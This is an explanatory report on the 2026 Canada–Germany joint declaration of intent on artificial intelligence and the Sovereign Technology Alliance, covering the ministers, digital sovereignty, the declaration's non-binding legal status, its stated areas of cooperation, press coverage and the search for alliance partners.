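# The Canada–Germany declaration of intent on artificial intelligence and the Sovereign Technology Alliance

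## Why Canada and Germany looked to each other on AI

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a Joint Declaration of Intent on Artificial Intelligence on 14 February 2026, on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference. That day they also launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, a platform for working with "trusted partners" on advanced technology. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the cooperation will centre on computing infrastructure, AI research and its commercial use, and talent.

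Canada and Germany already had close research and trade ties. They opened diplomatic relations in 1951 and signed a science and technology agreement in 1971. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Germany relations* reports more than 1,500 joint research projects since then. Germany is Canada's largest trading partner in the European Union and its sixth-largest for goods overall, with C$30.5 billion of two-way merchandise trade in 2024. In December 2025, Solomon and Wildberger announced a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance and promised an AI declaration as one of its first results (*Joint statement by Canada's Minister Solomon and Germany's Minister Wildberger*, 2025).

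The two governments chose AI mainly because politicians in both countries had come to see their reliance on American technology as a weakness. They acted when they did largely because American trade policy had made that weakness feel urgent.

### The two ministers

Solomon spent more than twenty years in journalism. He hosted political programmes on the Canadian broadcasters CTV and CBC and was a senior executive at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, according to the Government of Canada's *The Honourable Evan Solomon* (2025). Prime Minister Mark Carney made him the country's first federal AI minister on 13 May 2025, fifteen days after Solomon first won a seat in Parliament. Until then, the industry minister had been largely responsible for AI, the Canadian Press reported in *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025), published in the Lethbridge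 Herald. The previous government had introduced a bill to regulate "high-impact" AI systems, but it did not become law before the election.

He has no department of his own. The Government of Canada's *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage* (2025) designates two existing departments to support him. The Department of Industry, publicly called Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), also works for the industry minister, Mélanie Joly.

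Wildberger came from business and belonged to no party when he took office, but by the time of the signing he had joined Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats. In heise online's *Digital Minister wants to make Germany the "driving force of Europe"*, he promised that Germany would lead Europe in digitalisation. He heads the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS), which Merz created on 6 May 2025 with the *Organisationserlass des Bundeskanzlers* (2025), a decree published in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt. Merz combined parts of the Chancellery and five other ministries to form it. The new ministry took over digital sovereignty from the economics ministry, the government's "sovereign cloud" from the finance ministry, and the lead on applying the EU's AI Act from the justice ministry.

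Merz also required other parts of the federal administration to get the new ministry's consent for all significant IT spending. Defence, the tax administration, the foreign intelligence service, and police and security work are exempt. This power may matter more for digital sovereignty than the rest of the list, because it gives Wildberger a say in what software and cloud services the German state buys.

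Merz gave responsibility for "gigafactories", the EU's term for very large AI data centres, to the research ministry rather than the BMDS, and left quantum technology there too. The minister who signed the declaration, which concerns computing capacity, is therefore not responsible for Germany's biggest AI computing projects. The BMDS also took shape slowly. Eleven weeks after the decree, it could give neither its staff numbers nor its budget in the Bundesregierung's *Neuordnung der Digitalpolitik* (2025), a written reply to questions from the Greens in the Bundestag. It was still negotiating both with the ministries that had to give up staff.

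### What each country had and what it lacked

Accounts of the partnership usually present the two countries as complementary. heise online's *Bridging the Atlantic* describes Canada as a long-standing world leader in deep learning, and Germany as having a strong industrial base and expertise in applying AI in fields such as robotics and medical technology. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, trains networks of many layers of simple computing units on examples. Much of Canada's work on it is centred on three institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Mila also incubated LawZero, Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio's AI safety laboratory, which the two ministers discussed in Munich as a possible partner.

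Roughly speaking, Canada has the AI researchers but far less manufacturing than Germany in which to apply their work. Germany has been short of home-grown general-purpose AI models, as its choice of partners in 2025 suggests. When Berlin and Paris announced a plan for sovereign AI in public administration, in the BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), Germany's SAP was the business software partner and France's Mistral was the specialist AI company.

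Canada and Germany also share some weaknesses, which limits how far they can complement each other. Heise describes the aim as more independence from the platforms that dominate the market, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese DeepSeek. Those platforms run on enormous numbers of specialised chips, most of them from American designers such as Nvidia, and neither Canada nor Germany makes an equivalent. Both countries also rent much of their computing from American cloud companies. Pooling their resources would not fill these gaps, although it may let them pay for more chips and computing together.

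### What technological sovereignty means

Technological sovereignty is a country's ability to use, control and replace the technology it relies on without another state or a foreign company being able to cut off its access. It comes in degrees, and a country that imports most of its technology can still be fairly sovereign if it has several suppliers and could switch between them.

A US cloud provider that stores email and files for German public authorities may try to reassure them by setting up a German company with German staff and a data centre in Germany. Beckedahl (2026), in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung* ("Sovereignty-washing reaches the federal government"), objects that such a company still belongs to the same US corporation. The US Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data are stored abroad, also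 covers subsidiaries. Beckedahl points out that a representative of Microsoft France could not guarantee under oath that no data would go to US authorities.

The US could also gain leverage from being able to cut off a service, and for a government this may be worse than access to its files. Washington could use sanctions or export controls to forbid American companies to serve a particular customer, and the provider would have to comply or break US law. A public authority cut off this way would lose its email, or the security updates that keep its systems safe, and moving to another supplier can take years. If both sides in a tariff dispute know that Washington could do this, the dependent side has a reason to give way early, even if Washington never does it. The same applies to AI chips, whose export to China the US has restricted since 2022, and to AI models, since a company can cut off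 a customer's access overnight.

Supporters of digital sovereignty disagree about how much separation from US companies it requires. In a television interview on 1 November 2026, Wildberger said that American providers now build sovereign products from which no data flows out. Beckedahl compares these products to "light" cigarettes, a label the EU banned in 2003 because it misled smokers. *Wildberger: Digitale Souveränität bedeutet nicht Abschottung* (2026) reports Wildberger's general position that Europe needs more digital sovereignty but should not seal itself off from international partners. Canada fits that position rather well because it is a foreign partner that is neither American nor Chinese. Solomon has made a similar case in Canada. In an interview with Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, he called AI a foundational technology and explained why Canada needs sovereign digital alternatives.

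### Tariffs, Davos and the German debate

Canada had more pressing reasons than Germany to look beyond the United States. Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S.* presents President Donald Trump's trade policy as the background to the signing. Trump had warned of steep tariff increases on Canadian goods and had raised the possibility of a 100 per cent tariff if Canada made a major trade deal with China. The second threat extended the dispute beyond U.S.-Canada trade to Canada's dealings with a third country. In response, Carney sought to reduce Canada's economic reliance on the United States and build more partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

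Carney gave the policy its best-known statement at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, less than four weeks before Munich. He said the old international order had ruptured and would not return, and he urged middle powers to act together so that the great powers could not dominate them one by one. A middle power is a state with substantial economic and diplomatic influence that is not a superpower. In AI, the term usually covers any advanced country other than the United States and China. Carney included AI in his call for cooperation, so that countries like Canada would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

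In Germany the argument was more about technology than about tariffs. In July 2025 the Greens opened their questions to the federal government by describing Trump taking office with leading tech figures conspicuously behind him. They asked how dependent European governments, companies and citizens were on the products of large digital corporations. Wildberger has since made much the same argument from inside the government. In an interview with Peters (2026), *Ich halte Peter Thiels Ideen für extrem abwegig* ("I consider Peter Thiel's ideas extremely far-fetched"), he blamed decades of political neglect for Germany's dependence on US tech companies and said he was shocked that the country was only now waking up. He gave the interview seven months after Munich, so it is better evidence of how he later explained the policy than of why he signed.

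Both heise online and Global News treat the declaration as a response to Washington. Heise points to a White House AI plan intended to cement American dominance, and to threats of technology tariffs even against traditional allies. The official release does not mention the United States. In it, Solomon refers to "strategic technology dependencies" without saying on whom. The journalists' reading is still sound for Canada, whose prime minister had declared that he aimed to reduce reliance on the US, but for Germany it rests more on inference.

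Both governments also looked to other countries for partnerships on AI. Germany had already turned to France, and later in 2026 Wildberger signed a similar document with Estonia. The Government of Canada called the German declaration the latest in a series of bilateral AI initiatives.

### What a declaration of intent commits a government to

Whether a document between states is a treaty depends on whether they meant to bind themselves, not on its title. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". Lawyers judge the parties' intention mainly from the wording, where using "shall" rather than "intend" suggests a treaty. Governments can use the names loosely. The BMDS's *Deutschland und Estland schließen Innovationspartnerschaft* (2026) calls the same document both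 a "Memorandum of Understanding" and a *gemeinsame Absichtserklärung* (joint declaration of intent).

The Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament* distinguishes treaties, which create legal obligations for Canada, from memoranda and "arrangements", which can create "only moral or political commitments". Each department must decide which kind it is negotiating, in consultation with the foreign ministry's treaty lawyers, so that nobody can keep a treaty from the House of Commons by calling it something else.

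In rough outline, Cabinet approves a treaty's text before anyone signs it. After signature, the Library of Parliament explains, the government must not act against the treaty's object or purpose. The foreign minister then tables the treaty in the House of Commons with an explanatory memorandum and waits at least 21 sitting days, during which members may debate it and hold a vote. If the treaty requires a change in Canadian law, Parliament must pass that change before Canada ratifies. Otherwise the decision stays with the government because, as Ottawa told the Council of Europe, treaty-making in Canada is a prerogative of the Crown. No statute requires the government to table treaties, though it has been government policy since 2008. The bill on openparliament.ca, *Act to amend the Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development Act*, would require the House to debate and vote on major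 treaties. The Conservatives oppose it because they say it would burden Parliament too much.

A non-binding instrument does not go through these steps. Canada's treaty lawyers keep a registry of such documents, according to the Government of Canada's *Welcome to the Treaty Law Division*, but the policy on tabling treaties in Parliament does not apply to them.

German practice makes the same distinction. Article 59 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires the Bundestag's consent, in the form of a federal law, for treaties that regulate the federation's political relations or touch on matters of federal legislation. The government can conclude other treaties by itself. All federal ministries must follow the foreign office's treaty guidelines, the *Richtlinien für die Behandlung völkerrechtlicher Verträge* (2021), which begin by requiring a ministry to ask whether it could reach the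 same goal without a treaty. This requirement pushes ministries towards non-treaty instruments, for which Section 41 sets separate rules on drafting, review by the foreign office's treaty unit and storage in the political archive. Legal scholars writing on the Völkerrechtsblog describe the guidelines as an internal administrative rule, so the Bundestag has no part in enforcing them.

Natural Resources Canada's *Joint Declaration of Intent between Canada and Germany on Critical Minerals Cooperation* (2025), which the two countries' energy ministers signed in Berlin in August 2025, states that it "is not legally binding and does not create any financial commitment". The AI declaration very probably has the same legal weight, since the official release on it contains no sum of money, no deadline for results and no procedure for disputes. If one side to a non-binding declaration does nothing,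 the other has no legal claim, though it can complain or sign with someone else. Funding depends on what each parliament appropriates.

Even weak documents can lead to real activity. The Bundesregierung's *Joint statement by the leaders of Canada and Germany on critical minerals* (June 2026) credited the minerals declaration with a Canadian business mission to Munich and a high-level German delegation to a mining convention in Canada, both fairly inexpensive.

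Governments had used this form for AI before, in the 2024 *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* on AI safety. The two governments said they would share expertise on testing AI models, exchange staff and use each other's computing resources. The UK's AI Safety Institute was to share its priority access to a British research computer with its new Canadian counterpart for their joint work. The governments also agreed to work towards a memorandum of understanding, which would normally also be non-binding.

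Unlike the AI declaration, the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between Canada and the EU is a treaty with enforceable obligations. Germany takes part as an EU member because trade policy belongs to the EU, and Berlin could not have struck a tariff deal with Ottawa alone. Canada and the EU signed CETA in 2016, and most of it has applied provisionally since 21 September 2017, although not every member state has ratified it. According to the Government of Canada, goods trade between Canada and Germany was 43 per cent higher in 2024 than before CETA, though the agreement may not account for all of that growth. Germany ratified CETA on 20 January 2023, more than six years after it was signed, whereas Solomon and Wildberger signed the AI declaration 68 days after announcing the Digital Alliance.

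## December 2025 to February 2026: how the declaration was prepared and what it says

Those 68 days began in Montréal on 8 December 2025, when Solomon and Wildberger met on the margins of a meeting of G7 industry, digital and technology ministers. Canada was then chairing the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that includes the United States. The two ministers agreed to launch the Canada–Germany Digital Alliance and to finish a declaration on AI "in the coming months", and they finished it well within that time. The declaration, at least as the Canadian government describes it, is narrower than the list of subjects the ministers drew up in Montréal and doesn't assign tasks to anyone.

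### The Digital Alliance

In the joint statement that the Government of Canada published that day, the two ministers said they wanted to work together on AI, digital sovereignty, digital infrastructure, quantum technology, and startups and the digital economy. They set up the Alliance without a budget or a secretariat. Each side would choose "key contacts" in its own ministry to write a workplan.

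The ministers set no date for the workplan and did not promise to publish it, and neither government appears to have published one since. One would expect a workplan to set out who must do what and by when. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the two ministries have set any targets or, if they have, whether they have missed them.

The ministers were more specific about the declaration. They listed eight "potential areas of cooperation" for it:

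- Building and deploying compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need.
- Exchange on policy and "inter-operability", which in this context usually means making two countries' rules fit together well enough that a company can satisfy both without doing everything twice.
- Research and commercialization.
- Adoption of AI, especially industrial AI, used in manufacturing and other industry, and physical AI, which controls machines such as robots.
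- AI safety.
- Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, together with new algorithms. The ministers labelled this area "Frontier AI", the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.
- Attracting talent and making it easier for skilled people to move.
- Business engagement, innovation and entrepreneurship.

The list covers most of what a government can do about AI, but it leaves out military uses and chip manufacturing. The declaration calls the eight items "potential", which left both sides free to drop any of them.

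Ottawa put more weight on business in its own news release, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (Government of Canada, 2025). According to the release, the declaration was meant to encourage companies in both countries to commercialize and adopt AI, and the ministers emphasised "commercial champions" that could compete worldwide. The release adds large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to the Alliance's subjects but does not mention AI safety. These choices suggest that Ottawa was promoting the Alliance at home mainly as economic policy, though they may only reflect what a press office thought Canadians would want to read about.

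Before the Alliance, the two countries already had a standing channel in the German–Canadian High-Level Steering Group, which has dealt with trade, energy, climate and research since 2021.

Solomon also met European Union and British officials in Montréal. During the same G7 meeting, he signed two memoranda of understanding with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025), one covers AI and the other covers digital credentials and trust services, the tools people use to prove their identity and sign documents online. On 9 December, he discussed commercial digital infrastructure, AI safety and data policy with Ian Murray, Britain's minister for digital government, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada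 and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025).

The EU signed a memorandum on AI in Montréal, while a German text was still only promised. The memorandum already covered the adoption and responsible development of AI, and the EU writes the main AI law that applies in Germany. Germany could make a more practical contribution of its own through its companies, its research money and its public authorities as customers.

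### The quantum call

Only one item from Montréal had public money behind it, a joint call for proposals on quantum technology. Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers impractically long, and quantum sensors use it to measure things such as magnetic fields very precisely. Canada and Germany said the call would open in January 2026, and that the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), a federal research agency, and Germany's research ministry would lead it. Ottawa presented the call as a follow-up to what G7 leaders had agreed on quantum technology at their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta.

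The call was for Canadian and German companies that wanted to develop a product together. *Canada–Germany 2026 Quantum collaborative industrial research and development* (2026), from the grants consultancy Alberta Business Grants, summarises the Canadian terms. Each consortium needed at least one small or medium-sized Canadian company and one German company, with no ownership ties between them. The Canadian company could ask for up to C$700,000 over 12 to 24 months, to cover as much as 80 per cent of salaries, 75 per cent of employees' international travel and 50 per cent of contractors' fees. It had to have been in business for a year, with at least five full-time employees in Canada and no more than 500 in all. Universities and nonprofits could join and receive funding, while large companies had to cover their own costs. Nobody involved could be affiliated with an organisation on Canada's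 Named Research Organizations list, which covers institutions that the Canadian government considers a risk to research security.

Canada and Germany kept their funding separate. According to helloDarwin's *Canada–Germany 2026 Quantum collaborative industrial research and development call for proposals*, each country assessed the applications separately, then the two shared their results and chose the projects together. Each winner would sign a contract with the funding agency in its own country. This arrangement lets the two governments cooperate without sending taxpayers' money abroad, but each project needs approval from both.

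Canadian companies had to register by 5 February 2026, nine days before the signing in Munich, so the call cannot have resulted from the declaration. Full proposals were due on 24 April.

It is also unclear how much the Digital Alliance contributed to the call. Wildberger's ministry did not run the German side, because Merz had left quantum technology with the research ministry. Canada and Germany had also held joint calls for years. The *17th Call for proposals for joint industrial research and development (R&D) projects*, which the NRC ran with the German economics ministry, was open to every field of technology and took Canadian expressions of interest until 31 March 2026. The two countries would quite possibly have funded some joint quantum projects without the Alliance, though perhaps not in a call reserved for quantum technology.

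Germany had a similar quantum competition with Britain in 2026. Innovate UK, the British funding agency, offered British participants a total of up to £3 million through *UK-Germany Collaborative Innovation for Quantum Technologies 2026*. The summaries of the Canadian terms give a limit for each company but no total, so the size of the Canada–Germany programme depends on how many projects the two funders choose.

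The projects were supposed to start by December 2026 and end by December 2028. Neither government appears to have named the winners by early December 2026. The German Research Foundation (DFG) announced a later call in *Information for Researchers, No. 54* (2026). That call is a separate programme for academic researchers from several countries, and Canada's natural sciences research council handles its selection.

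### An unpublished text

Neither government appears to have published an English, French or German text of the declaration that the ministers signed on 14 February. The Government of Canada summarised it in a news release of about a page, most of which covers the purpose of the cooperation, the new Sovereign Technology Alliance and the ministers' remarks. The newswire copy of the release has five links for further reading, including Carney's Davos speech and a G7 leaders' statement on AI, but none to the declaration.

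The AI declaration has not been published, though publishing it would have been normal. Natural Resources Canada put the 2025 minerals declaration online, including the sentence that rules out legal and financial obligations. It also published the *Joint declaration of intent* that founded the two countries' hydrogen alliance. In that document, the two governments call themselves "the Participants", a word that treaty lawyers prefer to "Parties" when they do not want to create a treaty. Nobody outside government can check the AI declaration for similar signs that it is not legally binding.

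It is also impossible to tell whether a subject missing from the release, which is Ottawa's summary, is missing from the declaration too. The most detailed press account, by the German technology news site heise online, contains several points that the release does not, including a remark by Solomon that democracies should lead the way on secure and ethical technology. Heise's reporter therefore probably had a German briefing or the text itself. This makes the extra points credible, but heise is the only source for them.

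The table sets the December list beside the two accounts of February.

| Area proposed in December 2025 | Government of Canada release, February 2026 | Added by heise online |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | One of three main areas: "expanding secure compute infrastructure" | Joint expansion of data centres, joint investment models, energy efficiency |
| Policy exchange and interoperability | Background note on exchanges about AI strategies; an aim to help shape global standards | Exchange on ethical principles; cooperation on international standards |
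| Research and commercialization | One of three main areas: "accelerating" both | Combining Canadian research with German industrial strength |
| Industrial and physical AI | Only "industrial application", in a background note | Industrial AI and robotics as German exhibits at ALL IN |
| AI safety | Safe-by-design AI as a "potential area for future cooperation" | Transparent AI systems |
| Generative and frontier AI | Not named | Independence from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as an aim |
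| Talent attraction and mobility | One of three main areas: "strengthening talent development" | Exchange programmes |
| Business engagement | Support for startups and industry; Germany as ALL IN country of the year | Business-to-business events; a German pavilion at ALL IN |
| Not on the list | Nothing further | Defence and semiconductors |

No row lists a sum of money, a responsible body or a measure of success. The only date is September 2026, for ALL IN, Canada's large annual AI conference in Montréal. The newswire copy of the release omits the paragraph about the conference.

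### Computing capacity

In December the ministers wrote of "building and deploying" compute. In February the wording changed to "expanding" compute, and Ottawa added the word "secure". Solomon went further in his own statement by using the present tense: "we are expanding secure compute capacity". The release does not explain how Canada and Germany would do this together or how much capacity they intend to add.

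Heise reports that the two governments plan to expand data centres through joint investment models, and to pay particular attention to energy efficiency because modern language models use so much power. If this is a commitment, it is the most ambitious one in either account. But "joint investment models" could mean many things. The cheapest would be for each country to build at home and give the other's researchers some time on its machines, much as the UK promised Canada in 2024. The two governments could also buy chips together to get a better price. Or they could share the cost and ownership of one large data centre, which would be far more expensive and would need the consent of ministers who did not sign in Munich.

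A shared data centre would also fit awkwardly with the idea of sovereign compute, because it would be subject to the law of the country it stood in. If it were in Quebec, a German authority that kept its records there would still depend on a foreign state, though a friendlier one than it fears the United States might become. This matters a great deal for tax files or health records, but hardly at all for researchers who only want to train a model. Calling the data centre "secure" does not resolve the problem, since it could be very well protected against hackers and still be under another government's control.

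The ministers announced no target in megawatts, numbers of chips or hours of computing time for researchers from the other country. Either government could therefore count almost any new data centre at home as progress under the declaration.

### Research, industry and talent

The second main area, "accelerating AI research and commercialization", is hard to assess for a similar reason. Canada and Germany have funded research together since the 1970s, so some joint AI work would have gone ahead without the declaration. Judging whether the declaration accelerated this work would require knowing how much there was before, and neither the Canadian government nor heise gives a figure.

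The oddest omission is industrial and physical AI, which was the stated focus of the adoption area in December and is where the two countries complement each other best. The February release mentions it only in a background note about ministerial talks. Heise's account mentions it as something German companies would show visitors in Montréal. The ministers, or whoever wrote the release, most likely included it under "commercialization", since it would be strange to drop the best argument for the partnership.

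The absence of generative and frontier AI may be more significant. Heise describes the aim as independence from the dominant AI platforms, which a country cannot achieve unless somebody builds models that people would use instead. Neither account includes a plan for the two governments to build or pay for such a model. The February release also omits large language models, which the Alliance was supposed to cover according to the December release. Perhaps this is just realistic, since training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more and nobody in Munich offered any money.

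The wording on talent changed from "talent attraction and mobility" in December to "talent development to address critical skills gaps" in February. The change looks deliberate. To attract people and help them move, a government has to change visa rules and recognise foreign qualifications, which are mostly the responsibility of other ministries. Training people at home is easier to agree on. It also avoids a conflict of interest, because both countries are short of AI specialists and an engineer who leaves Toronto for Munich eases Germany's shortage but worsens Canada's. The exchange programmes that heise mentions would be a modest compromise, since participants normally return home.

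Of the measures announced, help for business comes closest to being checkable. Ottawa invited Germany to be country of the year at ALL IN, and heise reports that Germany planned its own pavilion there to help its companies find partners in North America. Heise calls this the first major practical test of the partnership. The test is rather easy to pass, because a pavilion costs little and needs no new law, and whether it leads to contracts depends on the companies.

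### Rules and AI safety

The two governments also became more cautious about policy. According to the background notes to the December release, Canada and Germany "are aligning" their national AI strategies and digital policies. In February, the wording changed to "are exchanging on". This is a weaker commitment, and closer to what they can do, because Germany applies the EU's AI Act, which it cannot change by agreement with Canada, and Canada has no comparable law to align with it.

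Canada and Germany have more freedom to cooperate on technical standards, the detailed specifications that companies follow when they test or document a product. The release includes an aim to "help shape global standards for emerging technologies", and heise reports plans for closer cooperation on international standards and ethical principles, so that AI systems remain transparent. Much of this work takes place in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where national delegations comment and vote, and two delegations carry a little more weight if they agree beforehand. Neither account includes a specific standard that Canada and Germany want to write or change.

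AI safety was a separate area in December, but the phrase does not appear in the February release. Wildberger instead speaks there of cooperation on "AI security". English-speaking specialists usually distinguish safety, which concerns harm from the AI system itself, including behaviour its makers did not intend, from security, which concerns protecting systems from attackers. German uses *Sicherheit* for both, so Wildberger may have meant safety and a translator may have chosen "security".

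The ministers also "discussed opportunities" to work with research organisations, among them Bengio's LawZero, on safe-by-design AI, meaning AI whose basic construction is supposed to prevent dangerous behaviour, as opposed to safeguards that developers add afterwards. According to the release, the declaration identifies "this work" as "a potential area for future cooperation". That wording is weaker than the statement that cooperation "will focus" on compute, research and talent. "This work" could mean LawZero's own research or safe-by-design research in general, so it is uncertain whether the declaration names the laboratory at all. The ministers promised LawZero nothing in February, and the public money came seven months later.

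The February release does not mention Canada's AI Safety Institute or any German counterpart, and it contains no plan to test models jointly. The Canada–UK statement of 2024 was firmer on safety, even though it was not a treaty.

### Defence and semiconductors

Only Heise reports that the cooperation is to include the defence sector and the semiconductor industry, to give the two countries technological sovereignty along the whole value chain, from components to finished systems. Neither subject was on the December list.

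Later events offer some support for this in the case of semiconductors. The two governments took up chips again in June 2026, in an industrial partnership (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains*, 2026), so any mention of them in the AI declaration did not settle the matter. Other ministers are responsible for this kind of industrial policy anyway. In the same month as the Munich signing, Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, and Katherina Reiche, Germany's economics minister, signed a separate declaration on strategic industries, particularly cars, batteries and critical minerals (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany to work together in key industrial sectors*, 2026).

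The claim about defence is harder to judge. The subject would naturally come up at a security conference, and both countries' armed forces have an obvious interest in AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. But neither Solomon nor Wildberger is responsible for defence, and Heise may have meant only that defence companies could take part in the business exchanges. Without the text, it is best to treat defence as a topic of discussion rather than an agreed area of cooperation.

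### How the press read the signing

Most of the early coverage followed the release closely. The Canadian Press (2026) reported the signing the same day in a short item based on the official statement and the ministers' quotes. It described the Sovereign Technology Alliance as "between the two countries", although Ottawa had presented it as a way of working with other trusted partners too. TahawulTech, a Middle Eastern technology news site, presented the signing as part of a race by governments to build domestic capability in *Canada and Germany sign AI declaration*.

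Global News and heise went further by linking the declaration to relations with the United States. The Global News headline described a "further drift away from U.S.", and heise wrote of a united front of middle powers. Neither quoted an opposition politician, a company or an independent researcher, so readers learned the ministers' hopes and the reporter's interpretation, but not whether anyone in the field expected the declaration to work. Global News also wrote that the AI agreement reflects a shared interest in reducing barriers and expanding digital trade, which appears to come from the release's background note on CETA, a separate agreement.

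The release gives the "drift" reading a fair amount of support. It mentions reducing strategic dependencies three times in about a page, once in Solomon's words, and Wildberger speaks of "strengthening our technological sovereignty". The dependencies that matter most are fairly obviously those on American companies. The release also links to Carney's Davos speech first in its list of further reading, which a government would not have done if it wanted to keep the signing separate from its quarrel with Trump.

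But this is evidence about motive, mostly Canada's. As far as is publicly known, the measures do not move either country away from American technology. The ministers announced no preference for Canadian or European suppliers and no limit on American ones. If the two countries expand their computing capacity, they will probably fill the new data centres with American chips, so in the short run a successful declaration could increase Nvidia's sales. The second link in the release's reading list is to an AI statement by the G7, which includes the United States.

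Germany's other diplomacy that month also suggests that "drift" is too strong a word for Berlin. Within days of Munich, Wildberger was in New Delhi to launch an AI pact with India. BMDS's *Deutschland und Indien schließen Pakt für KI* (2026) ("Germany and India conclude a pact for AI") traces the pact to a digital dialogue that the two countries began in 2017, during Trump's first term, and lists joint projects from January 2026 in AI, semiconductors, industrial automation, digital payments and startups. Canada was one of several partners for Berlin. A new European partner mattered more to Ottawa, which faced tariff threats from Trump.

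## February 2026: the Sovereign Technology Alliance and the case for and against it

Solomon and Wildberger launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in Munich to bring other countries into their cooperation. According to the Government of Canada, the two countries would use it to work with "trusted partners" on building sovereign AI capacity and reducing their dependence on foreign technology. The ministers announced no members besides Canada and Germany, and no secretariat, budget or rules for joining.

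The Sovereign Technology Alliance is easy to confuse with the Digital Alliance of December 2025, but it is also meant for countries other than Canada and Germany, the Digital Alliance's only members. The Government of Canada blurred this difference in June 2026, when it wrote that the declaration and the new alliance together "operationalized" the Digital Alliance.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

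Solomon began looking for members within days. On 19 February he met Karianne Tung, Norway's digitalisation minister, at an AI summit in New Delhi. In the Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), the two ministers "committed to exploring" Norway's participation. *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026), from the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, reports that Tung wanted robust options in AI and large language models and that Norway was "considering joining". In April, Finland's economic affairs minister, Sakari Puisto, made the same commitment in almost the same words in the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026).

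Both statements list possible areas of cooperation, including compute and AI models with safety built into their design. Neither explains what a member would pay, receive or promise. They also don't mention Germany, so it is unclear whether the German government has a say in who joins.

The two statements open with democracy, the rule of law and human rights, which suggests that "trusted" means democratic. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, likewise calls for a "coalition of aligned democracies". Canada's AI diplomacy is less selective overall. Three days after Munich, Solomon finished a visit to Riyadh. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026), the visit created opportunities for future work on AI. Ottawa also wants sovereign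 wealth from the United Arab Emirates to fund data infrastructure in Canada. If the alliance is only for democracies, that money will come from outside it and could create a new dependence.

On the day of the signing, The Star's *Microsoft, Ericsson lead global tech alliance for digital trust* (2026) reported on an industry alliance that used the word "trust" quite differently. Its members declare that they follow five principles, including strong corporate governance and secure development. A well-run American cloud company can easily follow them, but it can't change the fact that the US government can give it orders, which is what worries the Canadian and German governments.

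By June, Ottawa had larger plans for the alliance. Under its strategy, members would use common AI models, share digital infrastructure, get access to capital, do research together, agree on how to evaluate AI systems and open their public procurement to one another's "champions". In a release about the strategy, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) gave the alliance the more modest aims of attracting foreign investment, showcasing Canadian talent abroad and opening new markets for Canadian firms. Canada hardly needs an alliance for such ordinary trade promotion. In November, the session at Berlin's Digital Summit still had "Building a Sovereign Technology Alliance" in its title, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026).

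### How it differs from the India pact and Canada's other agreements

Four days after Munich, Wildberger launched a pact with India, which is a useful comparison because the BMDS published its full text. It has no budget either, but it is more specific about who will do the work. The two countries would carry it out through their existing digital dialogue, which already had a work plan for 2026 and 2027. They agreed to set up contact points for business associations and for students and skilled workers who want to move from India, and to choose some early pilot projects.

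India and Germany's pact went further than the Canadian one in some areas. The two countries named sector-specific language and vision models as something to develop together. They also agreed to avoid "unnecessary and restrictive regulatory frameworks", which is an odd promise for Germany to make because it has to apply the EU's AI Act. Wildberger justified the pact much as he had justified the one with Canada, by saying it would strengthen Germany's digital sovereignty.

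Canada had many other AI agreements. The Prime Minister's office counted 12 international partnerships in June, and the strategy reported 11 that dealt explicitly with AI. In May, Solomon agreed on a memorandum with Spain, which the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon, His Majesty King Felipe VI of Spain* (2026) described as a way to support innovation and attract investment. Canada is also setting up a three-way technology partnership with Australia and India.

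Canada and Germany chose fairly standard subjects. The unusual part was the plan to start with two countries, let others join, and eventually share models and infrastructure. Whether the plan is worthwhile depends on what the members would gain by pooling their resources.

### Chips

An AI product depends on several layers of technology: chips, the data centres that house them, the cloud services that rent them out, the models that run on them, and the applications that people use. Pooling resources helps where one country has something the other lacks, or where both would do better with more customers. It does little where both lack the same thing, as Canada and Germany mostly do with chips.

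The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, known as GPUs, and Ottawa acknowledges in its strategy that Canada relies almost entirely on factories abroad for such chips. Germany is stronger further up the supply chain, where Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers for the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells to makers of advanced chips. TSMC cannot make Nvidia's best chips without those machines, which gives Europe some leverage. Canada has some chip designers, such as Tenstorrent, which started in Toronto.

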